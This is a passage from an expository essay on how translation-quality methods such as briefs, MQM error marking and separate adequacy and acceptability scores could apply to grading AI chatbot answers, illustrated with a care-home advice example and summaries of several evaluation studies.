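- the locale, such as Colombia for a text in Spanish;
- the subject and type of text, such as a contract or an advertisement;
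- the register, including any honorifics;
- the terminology, with a glossary if there is one;
- the grade of translation, from low to high, and what an error could cost.

ASTM notes that specifications can be the basis for a metric but are not one themselves. In MQM, organizers build on the specifications by choosing, from a long list of error types, those that matter for them. ISO 5060, ISO's (2024) guidance on evaluating translations, uses error types and penalty points to produce a score. Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality* reports that evaluators classify errors with respect to "translation evaluation specifications". According to ATC's *What is ISO 5060 2024*, a departure from the specifications counts as an error, which is meant to keep the evaluator's stylistic preferences out of the score.

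A grader reads the specifications first and marks an error wherever a passage breaks one. If a passage breaks none and its meaning is right, the grader should accept it, even if they would have written it differently. When the specifications don't cover a point, it seems better to ask the client than to guess. Grading against specifications works well for a requirement such as formal address, but less well for "a suitable tone for bereaved relatives", because two graders can accept that requirement and still disagree about whether a text meets it.

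### Does a brief improve translations?

In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) tested how short briefs affect machine translation. They used 504 English items from BOUQuET, a test set with notes on each item's setting and tone. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, turned the notes into instructions, which a person then revised. One instruction was to translate "I am glad that you agree" as a casual, sarcastic message between female friends. The translating model produced a stiff French sentence with the formal *vous* when it had no instruction, but used the familiar *tu* and a lighter tone when it did.

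Four models translated the items into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, with and without instructions. Human annotators graded 160 translations in each language. They marked errors and scored how well each translation preserved the meaning from 0 to 100, as in ESA. They then gave a separate score on the same scale for "adaptedness", or how well the translation suited the purpose in the instruction. Gemini 3 Flash graded the full set in the same way. It always received the instruction, but no information about whether the translating model had received it.

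The table gives the average effect of instructions on Gemini's scores across the five languages.

| Translating model | Change in adaptedness | Change in meaning score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | +11.1 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | +9.1 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | +10.2 | +3.6 |

The smallest model often failed when it was also given an instruction. For Javanese, 45.5% of its outputs were in the wrong language or were not translations, compared with 7% without instructions. For the other models, the gains were greatest in informal text such as conversation and small in how-to guides. Google made both the translating models and the judge, but the gains were similar with Qwen3.5, which comes from another company.

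Most of the benefit came from describing the situation ("this is a conversation between friends") rather than from direct orders ("use an informal tone"). If this holds for AI answers, a brief should describe the user before giving style instructions. The larger models could also draft their own instructions from the surrounding paragraph, which recovered 71 to 80% of the gain in adaptedness. Developers can't write a brief for every conversation, so this may be a practical alternative, as long as someone checks the model's assumptions about the user.

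The human annotators' scores for meaning and adaptedness were strongly correlated (0.86). The two scores differed by more than 20 points on 12% of the translations, and on 21.4% of those from conversations. One Khmer translation scored 100 for meaning but 50 for adaptedness because the annotator found its tone "too harsh".

All this is good evidence that a brief improves the translation, but it is hardly evidence that a brief makes graders agree, because every grader saw the instructions and each language had only one human annotator. In all five languages, Gemini's scores matched the annotators' less closely on adaptedness than on meaning. Perhaps people find it harder to judge consistently whether a text suits its audience, but the gap could also reflect the individual annotators' tastes or a weakness in Gemini.

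### Model specifications as briefs

OpenAI's model specification and Anthropic's constitution already serve part of the purpose of a translation brief, since both set out principles for how a model should behave. Unlike a brief, they cover every user at once. This makes them closer to a company's style guide, which can require a polite tone but can't specify that a particular reader has just lost her husband.

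Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, examined how consistently AI judges apply such a document. They paired values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the paired values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by half. The final set had more than 410,000 requests.

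The researchers then tested replies from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, which they describe as the only detailed one publicly available at the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as judges. Each received the whole specification, a request and a reply, and labeled the reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

Of the 5,000 replies, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77% of replies, with an average of 72%, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. Claude was the strictest overall, but differences in strictness can't fully explain the disagreement, because o3 and Gemini flagged almost the same share of replies and still disagreed on 23% of them.

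Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the specification rather than oversights. In one case, a user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied it. The o3 judge passed the reply because it contained nothing false, while Claude failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The omission in P3 raises the same problem. In another case, the chatbot explained how banks assess loans. Claude accepted the reply as educational, but o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer that the chatbot was not a licensed adviser. Among the psychiatrists, Raters A and C disagreed about disclaimers in much the same way.

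Compliance can also be too coarse a standard. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defense, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others only refused, but all the replies passed as compliant. On other requests, all five models failed. This happened on 5.1% of the requests where their replies differed most, compared with 1.1% of requests in general. The researchers attribute such failures partly to conflicting principles, such as assuming that users mean well and withholding risky information.

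The judges were AI models and the requests were deliberately difficult, so the figures may not apply to human experts grading ordinary conversations. Every judge had the specification, so we can't tell how much it helped. The judges still disagreed a good deal, even though the specification was long and detailed. Zhang and colleagues suggest using these disagreements to find where a specification needs clearer definitions or more examples.

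### A brief for the care-home question

A brief for one reply can be much more specific. For the care-home question, it might be:

- **User:** a daughter in England who has cared for her mother alone for two years and is exhausted. Her mother can decide for herself and wants to stay at home.
- **Purpose:** to help the daughter prepare to talk to her mother. She does not want the chatbot to decide for her.
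- **Required content:** who has the legal right to decide, and the main alternatives to a care home, including help at home.
- **Style:** plain and kind, no more than 300 words.

It would settle some of the raters' differences but not all of them.

| Difference between the raters | Relevant part of the brief | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user is an exhausted carer or a son who wants to sell the house | Description of the user | Yes |
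| Whether leaving out home care is an error (P3) | Required content | Yes, though not how serious it is |
| Whether the carer's wellbeing comes first (P2) | None | No |

The raters never disagreed about the false legal claim (P1), but they now know which country's law to check. Rater 1 may object less to P2 after learning that the user is exhausted and not greedy. If so, part of the dispute was about who was asking. But Rater 1 could also hold that no amount of exhaustion entitles a daughter to put herself first in a decision about her mother's life. More detail about the daughter won't settle the remaining disagreement, because it is about what she and her mother are owed.

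We don't know how much real disagreement a brief would remove. The psychiatrist who worried about a person closing the chat seems to have had a particular kind of patient in mind, so the effect could be considerable. A developer could find out by giving briefs to a randomly chosen half of a group of raters and comparing how often the raters in each half disagree about which reply is better.

The developer could also add a line to the brief: "The reply must not rank the daughter's health above her mother's wish, or the reverse." All three raters would then have to mark P2 as an error, including Rater 3, who agrees with the statement. As with a fixed rule on disclaimers, their grades would match because the developer had decided the question for them.

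### Who should write the brief?

In translation, the client and the provider write the specifications together. ASTM encourages this even when the client arrives with a list of requirements, so that both expect the same things from the finished text. An AI developer often fills both roles and also employs the graders. Pym's complaint about mercenaries then becomes relevant, because if the developer decided that the purpose of a reply was to keep the user happy, graders who followed the brief perfectly could give flattery top marks.

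Nord's idea of loyalty suggests that the developer could offer some protection by publishing the brief with the grades, so that outsiders can see which value judgments it contains. But disclosure would probably achieve less here than it did for her New Testament translation. A reader who dislikes that translation's preface can buy another Bible, but a chatbot's user is unlikely to see the graders' brief and can't ask for a reply from a model trained under a different one. Loyalty would also mean considering the mother, who has the most to lose and isn't part of the conversation.

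Different people could reasonably have authority over different lines. The daughter knows her own situation and what she wants help with. A lawyer can check the legal content, and social workers can say which alternatives a competent reply should mention. None of them has special authority to rank the mother's wish against the daughter's health, and the daughter has a personal interest in the answer. The developer can leave out the line that ranks them and accept that the raters will disagree about P2, or include it and take responsibility for the choice.

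## Scoring adequacy and acceptability separately

If the brief doesn't cover P2, the three raters still have to grade the care-home reply. A single grade would mix their agreement about the false legal claim with their disagreement about the advice. Translation researchers have often asked for two scores instead, one for how well a translation keeps to its source and one for how well it reads in the new language. WMT stopped doing this after 2007, and several researchers now want to bring it back.

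### Toury's initial norm

Gideon Toury argued that every translator faces a basic choice between the norms of the source text and its culture and those of the culture that will read the translation. He called this choice the initial norm. In his terms, a translation that leans toward the source is adequate, and one that leans toward its readers is acceptable. For example, keeping a Japanese business letter's opening remarks about the season leans toward adequacy, while replacing them with "I hope you are well" leans toward acceptability.

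Real translations mix adequacy and acceptability. The translator of a novel may keep the characters' names and the long sentences but convert kilometers to miles and tone down the swearing. Toury thought scholars could discover a culture's norms by looking for regularities in the translations it produces. These norms change, so a translation that readers admired can seem stilted to their grandchildren.

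Toury wanted to describe translations, not grade them, and he didn't consider an adequate translation better than an acceptable one. Using his terms for two scores is therefore an adaptation. It differs slightly from his model, in which the translator moves between two poles, because a text can score high on both scales or low on both.

### Three meanings of adequacy

Scholars and engineers use "adequate" in at least three ways. Suppose the Japanese letter also announces a new delivery date, and someone translates only that date for a warehouse manager.

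| Use of the word | What "adequate" means | Is the translated date adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Toury | Follows the norms of the source text and its culture | No, because it drops the courtesies that such a letter requires |
| Machine translation | Preserves the meaning of the source | Partly, because it keeps the date and loses the rest |
| Skopos theory | Fits the purpose of the translation | Yes, if the manager needs only the date |

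Toury's sense of adequacy is also broader than the machine-translation sense. A prose translation of a sonnet can preserve everything the poem says while ignoring its rhyme and meter, which are among the source's norms. From here on, adequacy means how far a text keeps to what its source says and requires. This is close to the machine-translation sense, which researchers also call "accuracy" or "fidelity".

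Acceptability is how far a text meets its readers' norms, so it is broader than fluency. The phrase "sex scandal" in Nord and Berger's New Testament is fluent modern German, but their reviewer thought it unacceptable in a Bible. The difference matters even more for AI answers, because chatbots nearly always write fluently. None of the three raters objects to the grammar of the care-home reply. Evidence about fluency scores is therefore only indirect evidence about acceptability scores.

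### How WMT lost its second score

*(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) compared WMT's original five-point scales for adequacy and fluency with two kinds of ranking. More than 100 people together spent 330 hours on the work. Some items went to several judges, and some went to the same judge twice.

| Task | Kappa between judges | Kappa of judges with themselves | Average time per sentence or phrase |
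|---|---|---|---|
| Grading fluency | 0.250 | 0.537 | 26 seconds for both grades |
| Grading adequacy | 0.226 | 0.468 | (as above) |
| Ranking whole sentences | 0.373 | 0.623 | 20 seconds |
| Ranking short phrases | 0.540 | 0.738 | 11 seconds |

Two judges gave the same adequacy grade only 38% of the time. The kappas may even be too high, because their calculation assumes that judges grading at random would use all five grades equally often. If judges favored the middle of the scale, they would agree by chance more than 20% of the time.

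Differences in strictness don't seem to explain much of this. When the organizers turned the grades into rankings, which removes those differences, the kappas rose only to 0.281 for fluency and 0.307 for adequacy. The lack of instructions is a more likely cause, since many judges made up their own rules or used the grades to rank the sentences in front of them.

Callison-Burch and colleagues also suspected that people could not tell adequacy from fluency, because the two scores were highly correlated. But the correlations they cite compare whole systems. For each of twelve combinations of language pair and test set, they ranked five to eight systems on each score, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.714 to 1. On German news translated into English, for example, Saarland University's system came last on both scores and SYSTRAN's came first on both. A system that garbles its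 sentences will usually lose meaning and sound bad, so the rankings would be similar even if every judge distinguished perfectly between adequacy and fluency.

Judges also disliked the scales. According to Bojar and colleagues, they complained that long sentences, often with scrambled words, were extremely hard to grade. That complaint applies less now that machine translations are usually readable.

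WMT collected both scores again in its 2016 pilot of direct assessment, this time as separate tasks. Fluency judges saw no reference translation. The most fluent Russian-to-English system ranked only sixth for adequacy, so the two scores were no longer redundant. The organizers treated adequacy as the main score and used fluency to break ties, since a text can be fluent without conveying anything from the source.

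Graham (2016) reported in *Direct Assessment* that WMT was considering using the new method alone the following year. The method's results closely matched those of ranking, and it seemed to need about half the annotation time. By 2018, the official ranking was based on adequacy alone.

### The trade-off between accuracy and naturalness

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* that a single score can't measure both how accurate a translation is and how natural it sounds. For example, the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" can be translated as "My teacher is nice", which sounds natural but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, or as "My female teacher is nice", which keeps it but sounds odd.

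They define accuracy as a translation's average closeness in meaning to a reference, which may be the source text, a professional translation or both. Naturalness is a property of everything a program produces, not of single sentences. A program is perfectly natural if no critic could reliably tell its translations from text that people originally wrote in that language. The argument then runs as follows:

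1. Accuracy and naturalness are different goals. A program that ignored its input and printed random sentences from German newspapers would be perfectly natural and useless.
2. Take the program with the highest possible accuracy. Its translations, taken together, contain a certain mix of words and constructions.
3. The program is also perfectly natural only if this mix is identical to the mix in ordinary text.
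4. What counts as ordinary text should not depend on the source language. Otherwise, natural English would be one thing in translations from German and another in translations from Japanese.
5. If evaluators choose their sample of ordinary text independently, the two mixes will almost never be identical. The most accurate program will therefore almost never be perfectly natural.

Flamich and colleagues then define a curve:

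A(N) = the highest accuracy that any program can reach while its naturalness is at least N

A(N), the highest accuracy available from programs with naturalness of at least N, can't rise as N rises, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer programs to choose from. For many ways of measuring naturalness, the curve also gets steeper, so the last gains in naturalness reduce accuracy the most. A program well below the curve can improve on both scores, but a program on the sloping part can improve on one only by getting worse on the other. This would explain why the two scores rose together when machine translation was poor and diverge now that it is good.

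The proof shows that a trade-off exists but not how large it is. Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between similar languages, such as Spanish and Catalan. Their definition of naturalness also covers more than style. Accurate translations of German news will mention Berlin more often than American newspapers do, so a critic could tell the two apart even if every translated sentence were perfect English. Evaluators can reduce the problem by comparing translations with ordinary text on the same topics.

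To draw the curve, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash produce 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in WMT's 2024 test set. They then picked the best translation of each sentence under many different weightings of accuracy against naturalness. They measured naturalness by how predictable the text was to another language model. The curve had the predicted shape, but this is weak confirmation, because picking the best candidate at each weighting will produce such a curve from almost any set of candidates.

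The human grades are better evidence. Among the weaker systems in WMT's 2024 campaign, adequacy and fluency rose together, but among the best, the more adequate systems tended to be less fluent. This pattern was clearest for English into German and Japanese into Chinese. A system from Unbabel had the best automatic scores that year, and its developers had apparently tuned it to one of the accuracy metrics. Human raters found it quite accurate but less fluent, and they preferred other systems.

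Flamich and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy and naturalness as two separate scores. The best balance depends on the text, since a contract needs accuracy more than a novel does. The brief for each translation job could state the right balance.

### Why two scores can look like one

Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, offer another explanation for the old correlations. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern in the whole of a dataset disappears or reverses within its parts. One of their examples is three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", with scores out of 25:

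| Verb in the translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| *gab* ("gave") | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| *habe ... ausgestellt* ("issued", as in ordinary speech) | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| *stellte ... aus* ("issued", as in formal writing) | 25.0 | 23.0 |

Among translations of this sentence, the more accurate ones are less fluent. Across many sentences, though, accuracy and fluency can rise together, because translations of easy sentences tend to be better on both counts than translations of hard ones. Anyone choosing among translations of one sentence still faces the trade-off, whatever the correlation across the whole collection.

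Lim and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. If x is the source and y a translation, then for a given source:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

The left side is the probability of the translation given the source. On the right, p(x | y) is high if the translation preserves the source's content, and p(y) is high if the translation is likely text in its language. Good translations of the same sentence should have roughly the same value on the left, and therefore roughly the same product on the right, so a translation with a higher value for one factor must have a lower value for the other. When the researchers estimated these probabilities with a translation model, most sentences in three collections of translations showed this trade-off. Across each whole collection, however, the two factors were positively correlated, with correlations between 0.625 and 0.685.

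In human grades, most sentences again showed a trade-off, both in WMT's data and in a collection of translations by people learning to translate between Russian and English. The correlation across all the WMT data was positive (0.392), but across the learners' translations it was close to zero (−0.085), so the full reversal appeared in only one of the two collections. The sentences with the strongest trade-offs in the model's scores were also not those with the strongest trade-offs in human grades, so the argument from probability may explain little about how people grade.

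The scoring method could also account for some of the trade-off in the human scores. Researchers calculated these scores from marked errors instead of having raters give them directly, and each error counted against either accuracy or fluency. If two translations have about the same number of errors, the one with more accuracy errors must have fewer fluency errors.

Even so, Lim and colleagues identify a mistake that AI developers could easily repeat. Suppose a developer finds that adequacy and acceptability scores are highly correlated across thousands of replies and drops one of them to save money. The correlation might come from easy questions, to which most replies are both correct and inoffensive. Before dropping either score, the developer should check whether the two are also correlated among different replies to the same question.

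### Thirteen translators and 3,976 translations

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of two-score grading. It introduced a protocol called RATE and applied it to English fiction, news, social media and speech from WMT's 2024 campaign. Each of the 497 passages had one human translation into Russian and one from each of seven leading systems, which made 3,976 translations to grade.

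The raters were 13 professional translators with degrees in linguistics or translation. They had passed an editing test and an interview and then trained on the protocol. For each translation, they first marked each error, categorized it and rated its severity from 1 to 5. They then scored accuracy and fluency separately on 100-point scales. The instructions describe what each range of scores means, which WMT's 2007 instructions did not. An accuracy score of 70 to 89, for example, means a few minor problems of meaning.

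Popov and colleagues compared the results with two sets of grades made under ESA, which asks for only one overall score. One set came from WMT's own annotators, and the other from the researchers' in-house evaluators, native Russian speakers with advanced English who did not need a translation degree. A cluster in the table is a group of translation systems whose scores don't differ significantly.

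| | WMT's annotators (ESA) | In-house evaluators (ESA) | Professional translators (RATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translation | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per translation | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Clusters by overall score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Clusters by weighted error count | 4 | 5 | 8 |

RATE's overall score is the average of its accuracy and fluency scores. The professional translators could distinguish nearly all eight sets of translations, while WMT's annotators put seven of the eight in one cluster. The professionals took a median of more than 14 minutes per news translation.

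The separate scores also reveal something that the average conceals:

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 |
| Unbabel | 76.06 | 81.05 | 78.56 |
| Yandex | 73.87 | 82.82 | 78.34 |
| GPT-4 | 78.12 | 74.81 | 76.47 |
| ONLINE-G | 71.48 | 77.26 | 74.37 |
| Llama 3 | 71.36 | 68.98 | 70.17 |

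The human translation and Dubformer's have almost the same average score, but Dubformer's was more accurate and the human one more fluent. Claude 3.5 also beat the human translation on accuracy but came fifth on fluency. Someone choosing a system for contracts would look mainly at the accuracy column of this table, while someone choosing one for novels would care more about fluency.

The raters seem to have kept the two scores reasonably distinct. Popov and colleagues found that the number of meaning errors in a translation had a rank correlation of −0.65 with its accuracy score but only −0.27 with its fluency score. For errors of form, the correlations were −0.21 with accuracy and −0.61 with fluency. This partly answers the worry from 2007 that people can't tell accuracy and fluency apart. But the raters had just sorted the errors into categories, which may have reminded them to treat the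 scores separately.

The study is limited to one language pair and systems from 2024. Each protocol also had different raters, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from RATE and how much from better-qualified people who took more time. The in-house evaluators, using the same protocol as WMT's annotators, marked five times as many errors, which suggests that the choice of raters mattered a great deal. Finding more errors or more clusters also doesn't prove that the grades are right, since a fussy rater with consistent tastes would produce both.

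The paper gives no figure for how closely two translators agreed on accuracy or fluency, which is what a developer whose experts disagree would most want to know. It includes only one human translation, so that translation's third place on accuracy is weak evidence about translators in general.

There is also a conflict of interest. Five of the six authors work for Yandex, whose system came sixth on accuracy but third on fluency, so a protocol that gives more weight to fluency improves its ranking. That doesn't show the grading was biased, but replication by another group would be valuable.

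### What an AI answer should be adequate to

No one seems to have tried this split on value-laden answers, so what follows is an inference from translation. A rater who scores adequacy needs something to compare the text with. A translation has its source, and an AI answer has three possible substitutes:

- **The evidence.** English law shows that P1 is false.
- **The user's request.** The daughter asked for help with a decision, so an essay on the history of care homes would be inadequate, even if every word were true.
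- **The brief.** It requires the main alternatives to a care home, so P3 is an omission.

Following the user's request and staying within the evidence can conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' test, one user wanted a paragraph promising that cloud computing would halve costs. A chatbot that followed the request would have written it, but the promise might have had no support. One rater could call that paragraph adequate because it follows the request, and another could call it inadequate because it goes beyond the evidence. The developer should decide in advance which criterion takes priority, or ask raters to score the two separately.

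A text can be adequate to its source without including everything in it. Popov and colleagues told their raters that a good translation sometimes leaves things out, such as a repeated phrase that adds nothing. Similarly, a 300-word reply about care homes can't cover all of English law on mental capacity. The brief helps because it states which facts the reply must include.

### Acceptable to whom?

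A translation's readers are usually easy to name, but evaluators still have to decide whose language sets the standard. In Flamich and colleagues' theory, they do this before measuring anything, by choosing the sample of text that counts as natural. They may remove slurs from the sample or limit it to one field.

For the care-home reply, the relevant norms could be the daughter's, her mother's, those of social workers or those of the general public. The three raters have each applied their own. A developer could give them either of two instructions:

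- "Score how acceptable this reply would be to most daughters in the user's position."
- "Score how acceptable this reply is by your own professional standards."

The first requires a prediction. If the raters disagree, the developer can ask some daughters. This is close to Toury's method of discovering norms by observation. But a common attitude can still be a bad one. If most daughters thought that an elderly parent's wishes hardly matter, a reply that ignored the mother would get a high score.

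The second instruction has raters give their own judgment, and no survey can show that Rater 1 is wrong to put autonomy first. It makes better use of the raters' expertise, but a score such as "Acceptability 45" means little unless the developer also records the rater's framework, such as putting the mother's autonomy first. Mixing the two instructions would be worse than using either one, because some raters would report their own views and others would guess at someone else's.

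### The care-home reply with two scores

Suppose the raters follow the second instruction and score the original reply (Reply A) from 0 to 100. They also score an invented Reply B, which states the law correctly, mentions help at home and advises the daughter to respect her mother's wish.

| | Reply A: adequacy | Reply A: acceptability | Reply B: adequacy | Reply B: acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
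| Rater 1 (autonomy) | 60 | 45 | 88 | 85 |
| Rater 2 (family duty) | 58 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Rater 3 (carer's health) | 62 | 80 | 87 | 40 |

For Reply A, the adequacy scores differ by at most 4 points and the acceptability scores by as much as 50. The raters agree that the reply has substantial factual errors and omissions, which a developer can correct without settling any question about values, but they disagree about its advice. If each rater had instead given a single score, the average of the two, the results would have been 52.5, 44 and 71. The developer would have seen a 27-point spread without knowing what caused it.

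Reply B shows that the raters differ in more than strictness. All three rank B above A on adequacy, but they disagree on the order for acceptability, where Raters 1 and 2 prefer B and Rater 3 prefers A.

The difference could matter in training. With one combined score, Rater 3 would still prefer A, by 71 to 63.5. If the developer recorded only that preference, a reward model would learn from an example in which the reply with the false legal claim won. With two scores, the developer can train the model on the three raters' agreement that B was more adequate, and handle their disagreement about the advice separately.

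Separate scores can't show who is right about P2. They also lose their advantage if the developer averages them, because advice that the raters like could then offset a false claim. WMT avoided this in its 2016 pilot by ranking on adequacy first. The same rule could work for AI answers that differ clearly in adequacy, but it would rarely help to choose between two accurate replies with opposite advice.

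### Where the split breaks down

Facts and values don't always separate neatly. Under the brief, for example, P3 is an omission, but the raters still have to judge how many points to deduct for it. Some words also combine description with judgment. If a reply told the daughter that she would be "abandoning" her mother, a rater could call this inaccurate, unacceptable or both.

The choice of facts can bias a reply in a less obvious way. A reply could cite only true findings about exhausted carers and never mention how a move might affect the mother. Each sentence would pass an adequacy check, but the reply as a whole would favor one side. Raters may also disagree about whether such an omission counts as inaccuracy, as Zhang and colleagues' AI judges did over the science curriculum that left out evolution.

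A workable rule would be to count a problem against adequacy only if the rater can point to the law, the evidence, the request or a line of the brief that the answer contradicts. Every other problem would count against acceptability. The rule should make the boundary consistent, though still artificial, and it limits how far a rater can present a value judgment as an error of fact. However, the developer can still move a contested point from acceptability to adequacy by adding a line to the brief.

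Raters may also let one score influence the other, even when the definitions are clear. Someone who dislikes a reply's advice may judge its facts more harshly, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study scored the likelihood and severity of harm separately, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.914. The halo effect could explain this, but replies that are likely to cause harm may also tend to cause worse harm. The results from RATE are more encouraging, although grammatical errors are probably easier to separate from errors of meaning than facts are from values.

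Having different people give the two scores should help keep them separate. ARPA's evaluators, and WMT's in 2016, judged fluency without seeing the source or a reference, so a mistranslation could not affect their view of the style. Similarly, a lawyer could check the care-home reply against the law while other raters judged its advice in a version with the legal error corrected. This would cost more, and those raters would be judging a reply that no user received. They would also need to know about any error that affects the advice itself. For example, if the daughter had no power to move her mother, advice to go ahead with the move would be worse than it first appeared.

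A developer could measure the halo effect before paying for separate raters by having one group score the care-home reply with the false legal claim and another score it with the claim corrected. Adequacy scores should be higher for the corrected reply and acceptability scores about the same, unless the raters consider honesty about the law part of what makes advice acceptable. The developer could test for the reverse effect by changing only the advice. A change in adequacy scores would then be a clear warning, because the reply's statements about the law and its list of alternatives would be unchanged.

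## Marking errors instead of giving an overall score

Rater 1's acceptability score of 45 doesn't show which sentence of the care-home reply the rater objected to. Many translation graders instead mark each fault in the text and use a formula to turn the marks into a score.

### One MQM annotation

MQM's long catalog of error types came from European research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) put together a version for general machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*.

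Suppose a program translates the German sentence "Sie haben gestern das Treffen wieder verschoben." as "He postponed the meeting yesterday again", without a period. Under Freitag's instructions, a rater would work as follows:

1. **Read in context.** The rater reads the whole document in order, with the original alongside. *Sie* can mean "they" or a polite "you", and only the surrounding text shows which. "He" is wrong either way.
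2. **Mark the span.** The rater highlights "He", then "yesterday again", then the place where the period should be. Each fault gets its own mark, up to five per segment (usually a sentence). If the translation leaves something out, the rater highlights the missing words in the original.
3. **Choose the category.** "He" is a mistranslation, which comes under accuracy. The word order is awkward, which comes under style. The missing period is a punctuation error, under fluency.
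4. **Choose the severity.** A real error of translation or grammar is major, and a small imperfection is minor. "He" is major and the other two are minor.
5. **Compute the score.** A major error costs 5 points, a minor one 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. The total is 6.1.

Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). A segment too garbled for raters to tell its errors apart gets 25, the same as a segment with five major errors. A segment's final score is the average of its raters' scores.

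The main categories in this version are:

| Category | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Addition, omission, mistranslation, untranslated text |
| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, register, inconsistency |
| Terminology | Wrong term for the context, inconsistent use of terms |
| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale convention | Wrong format for dates, currencies, addresses and so on |

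The full catalog also has a category, "verity", that is closer to the faults of AI answers. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines it as how well a passage suits its audience's context and needs, covering legal requirements, completeness and factual errors. The false legal claim (P1) and the missing mention of home care (P3) would both fit there. Freitag and colleagues had little need for it, since a news translator isn't responsible for whether the story is true.

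### Older lists of errors

*Analytical assessment of legal translation* (Phelan, 2017) describes some of MQM's predecessors. Sical, a Canadian system from the 1970s, listed hundreds of possible errors for graders to look for in a 400-word sample.

The car industry preferred a much shorter list of error types. In 1997 the Society of Automotive Engineers began work with General Motors on J2450, a metric for translated service information. It has seven types: wrong term, syntax, omission, word structure or agreement, misspelling, punctuation and miscellaneous. The grader marks each error as serious or minor, adds up the points and divides by the number of words. A serious wrong term counts for 5 points and a minor one for 2, according to EC Innovations' *J2450*. If an error fits two types, the grader picks the one listed first. This rule is meant to keep graders consistent, according to Milestone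 Localization's *Introduction to SAE J2450*.

J2450 can probably be so short because everyone who orders a translated repair manual wants much the same thing, which is for the mechanic to fit the right part in the right way. SAE International's *J2450_201608 Translation Quality Metric* (2016) doesn't measure style, so it excludes texts where style matters, such as marketing literature and even owners' manuals.

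The American Translators Association (ATA) has a harder task because its graders decide who becomes a certified translator. The form in ATA's *Framework for Standardized Error Marking* (2023) divides errors into meaning transfer, writing quality and mechanics such as grammar and spelling. The maximum penalty is 16 points for an error of meaning and 4 for any other error.

ATA's "faithfulness" category is for translations that stray too far from the original, and its "literalness" category is for those that follow it too closely. To use either, a grader must have a view of the right balance. A list for AI answers would probably need similar opposing pairs, such as "too directive" and "too evasive", and two raters could then mark the same sentence for opposite faults.

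### The re-grading of WMT's 2020 campaign

Error marking became central to research on machine translation after Freitag and colleagues used it to re-grade translations from WMT's 2020 campaign. They took 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. They compared ten "systems" for each language pair, including three human translations into German and two into English.

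For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors, three per segment. Another six professionals gave each segment an overall score from 0 to 6, as did a group of crowd workers. WMT's original scores for translations into German came from researchers and translators. Its scores for translations into English came from crowd workers, who compared each translation with a human one rather than with the Chinese original.

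The new rankings were very different from WMT's. The table shows some of the largest changes (WMT had ranked ten translations into German and nine into English).

| Translation | WMT's original rank | Rank by professionals' overall scores | Rank by professionals' error marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into German: human translation A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Into German: human paraphrase | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Into German: OPPO's program | 2 | 5 | 5 |
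| Into English: human translation B | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Into English: DiDi's program | 2 | 9 | 9 |

The paraphrase was a human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. WMT's raters ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less expert raters prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

Error marking explains little of the new ranking, though, because the professionals who gave only an overall score also ranked every human translation above every program's output. The change seems to have come mainly from having professionals grade whole documents against the original. A developer who replaced scores with error marks but kept unqualified raters might gain little.

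The clearer benefit was in agreement between raters:

| | Error marks (MQM) | Overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| English into German | 0.584 | 0.304 |
| Chinese into English | 0.412 | 0.169 |

These figures probably make error marking look somewhat better than it is. Freitag and colleagues sorted the MQM scores into seven bands to match the seven points of the overall scale. The second band covers scores above 0 and up to 5, so a rater who found one minor error and a rater who found one major error count as agreeing. The two methods also had different raters. Still, the gap is large in both language pairs, and it makes sense that people agree more when they have to point to something in the text. The marking cost three times as much as the overall scores.

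#### How they chose the weights

Freitag and colleagues fixed a minor error at 1 point and tried values from 1 to 10 for a major one. They also tried lower weights for minor punctuation errors. Punctuation accounted for about a fifth of all the errors marked in German, often for something as trivial as the wrong style of quotation mark. (A comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat, grandma", still counts as major.)

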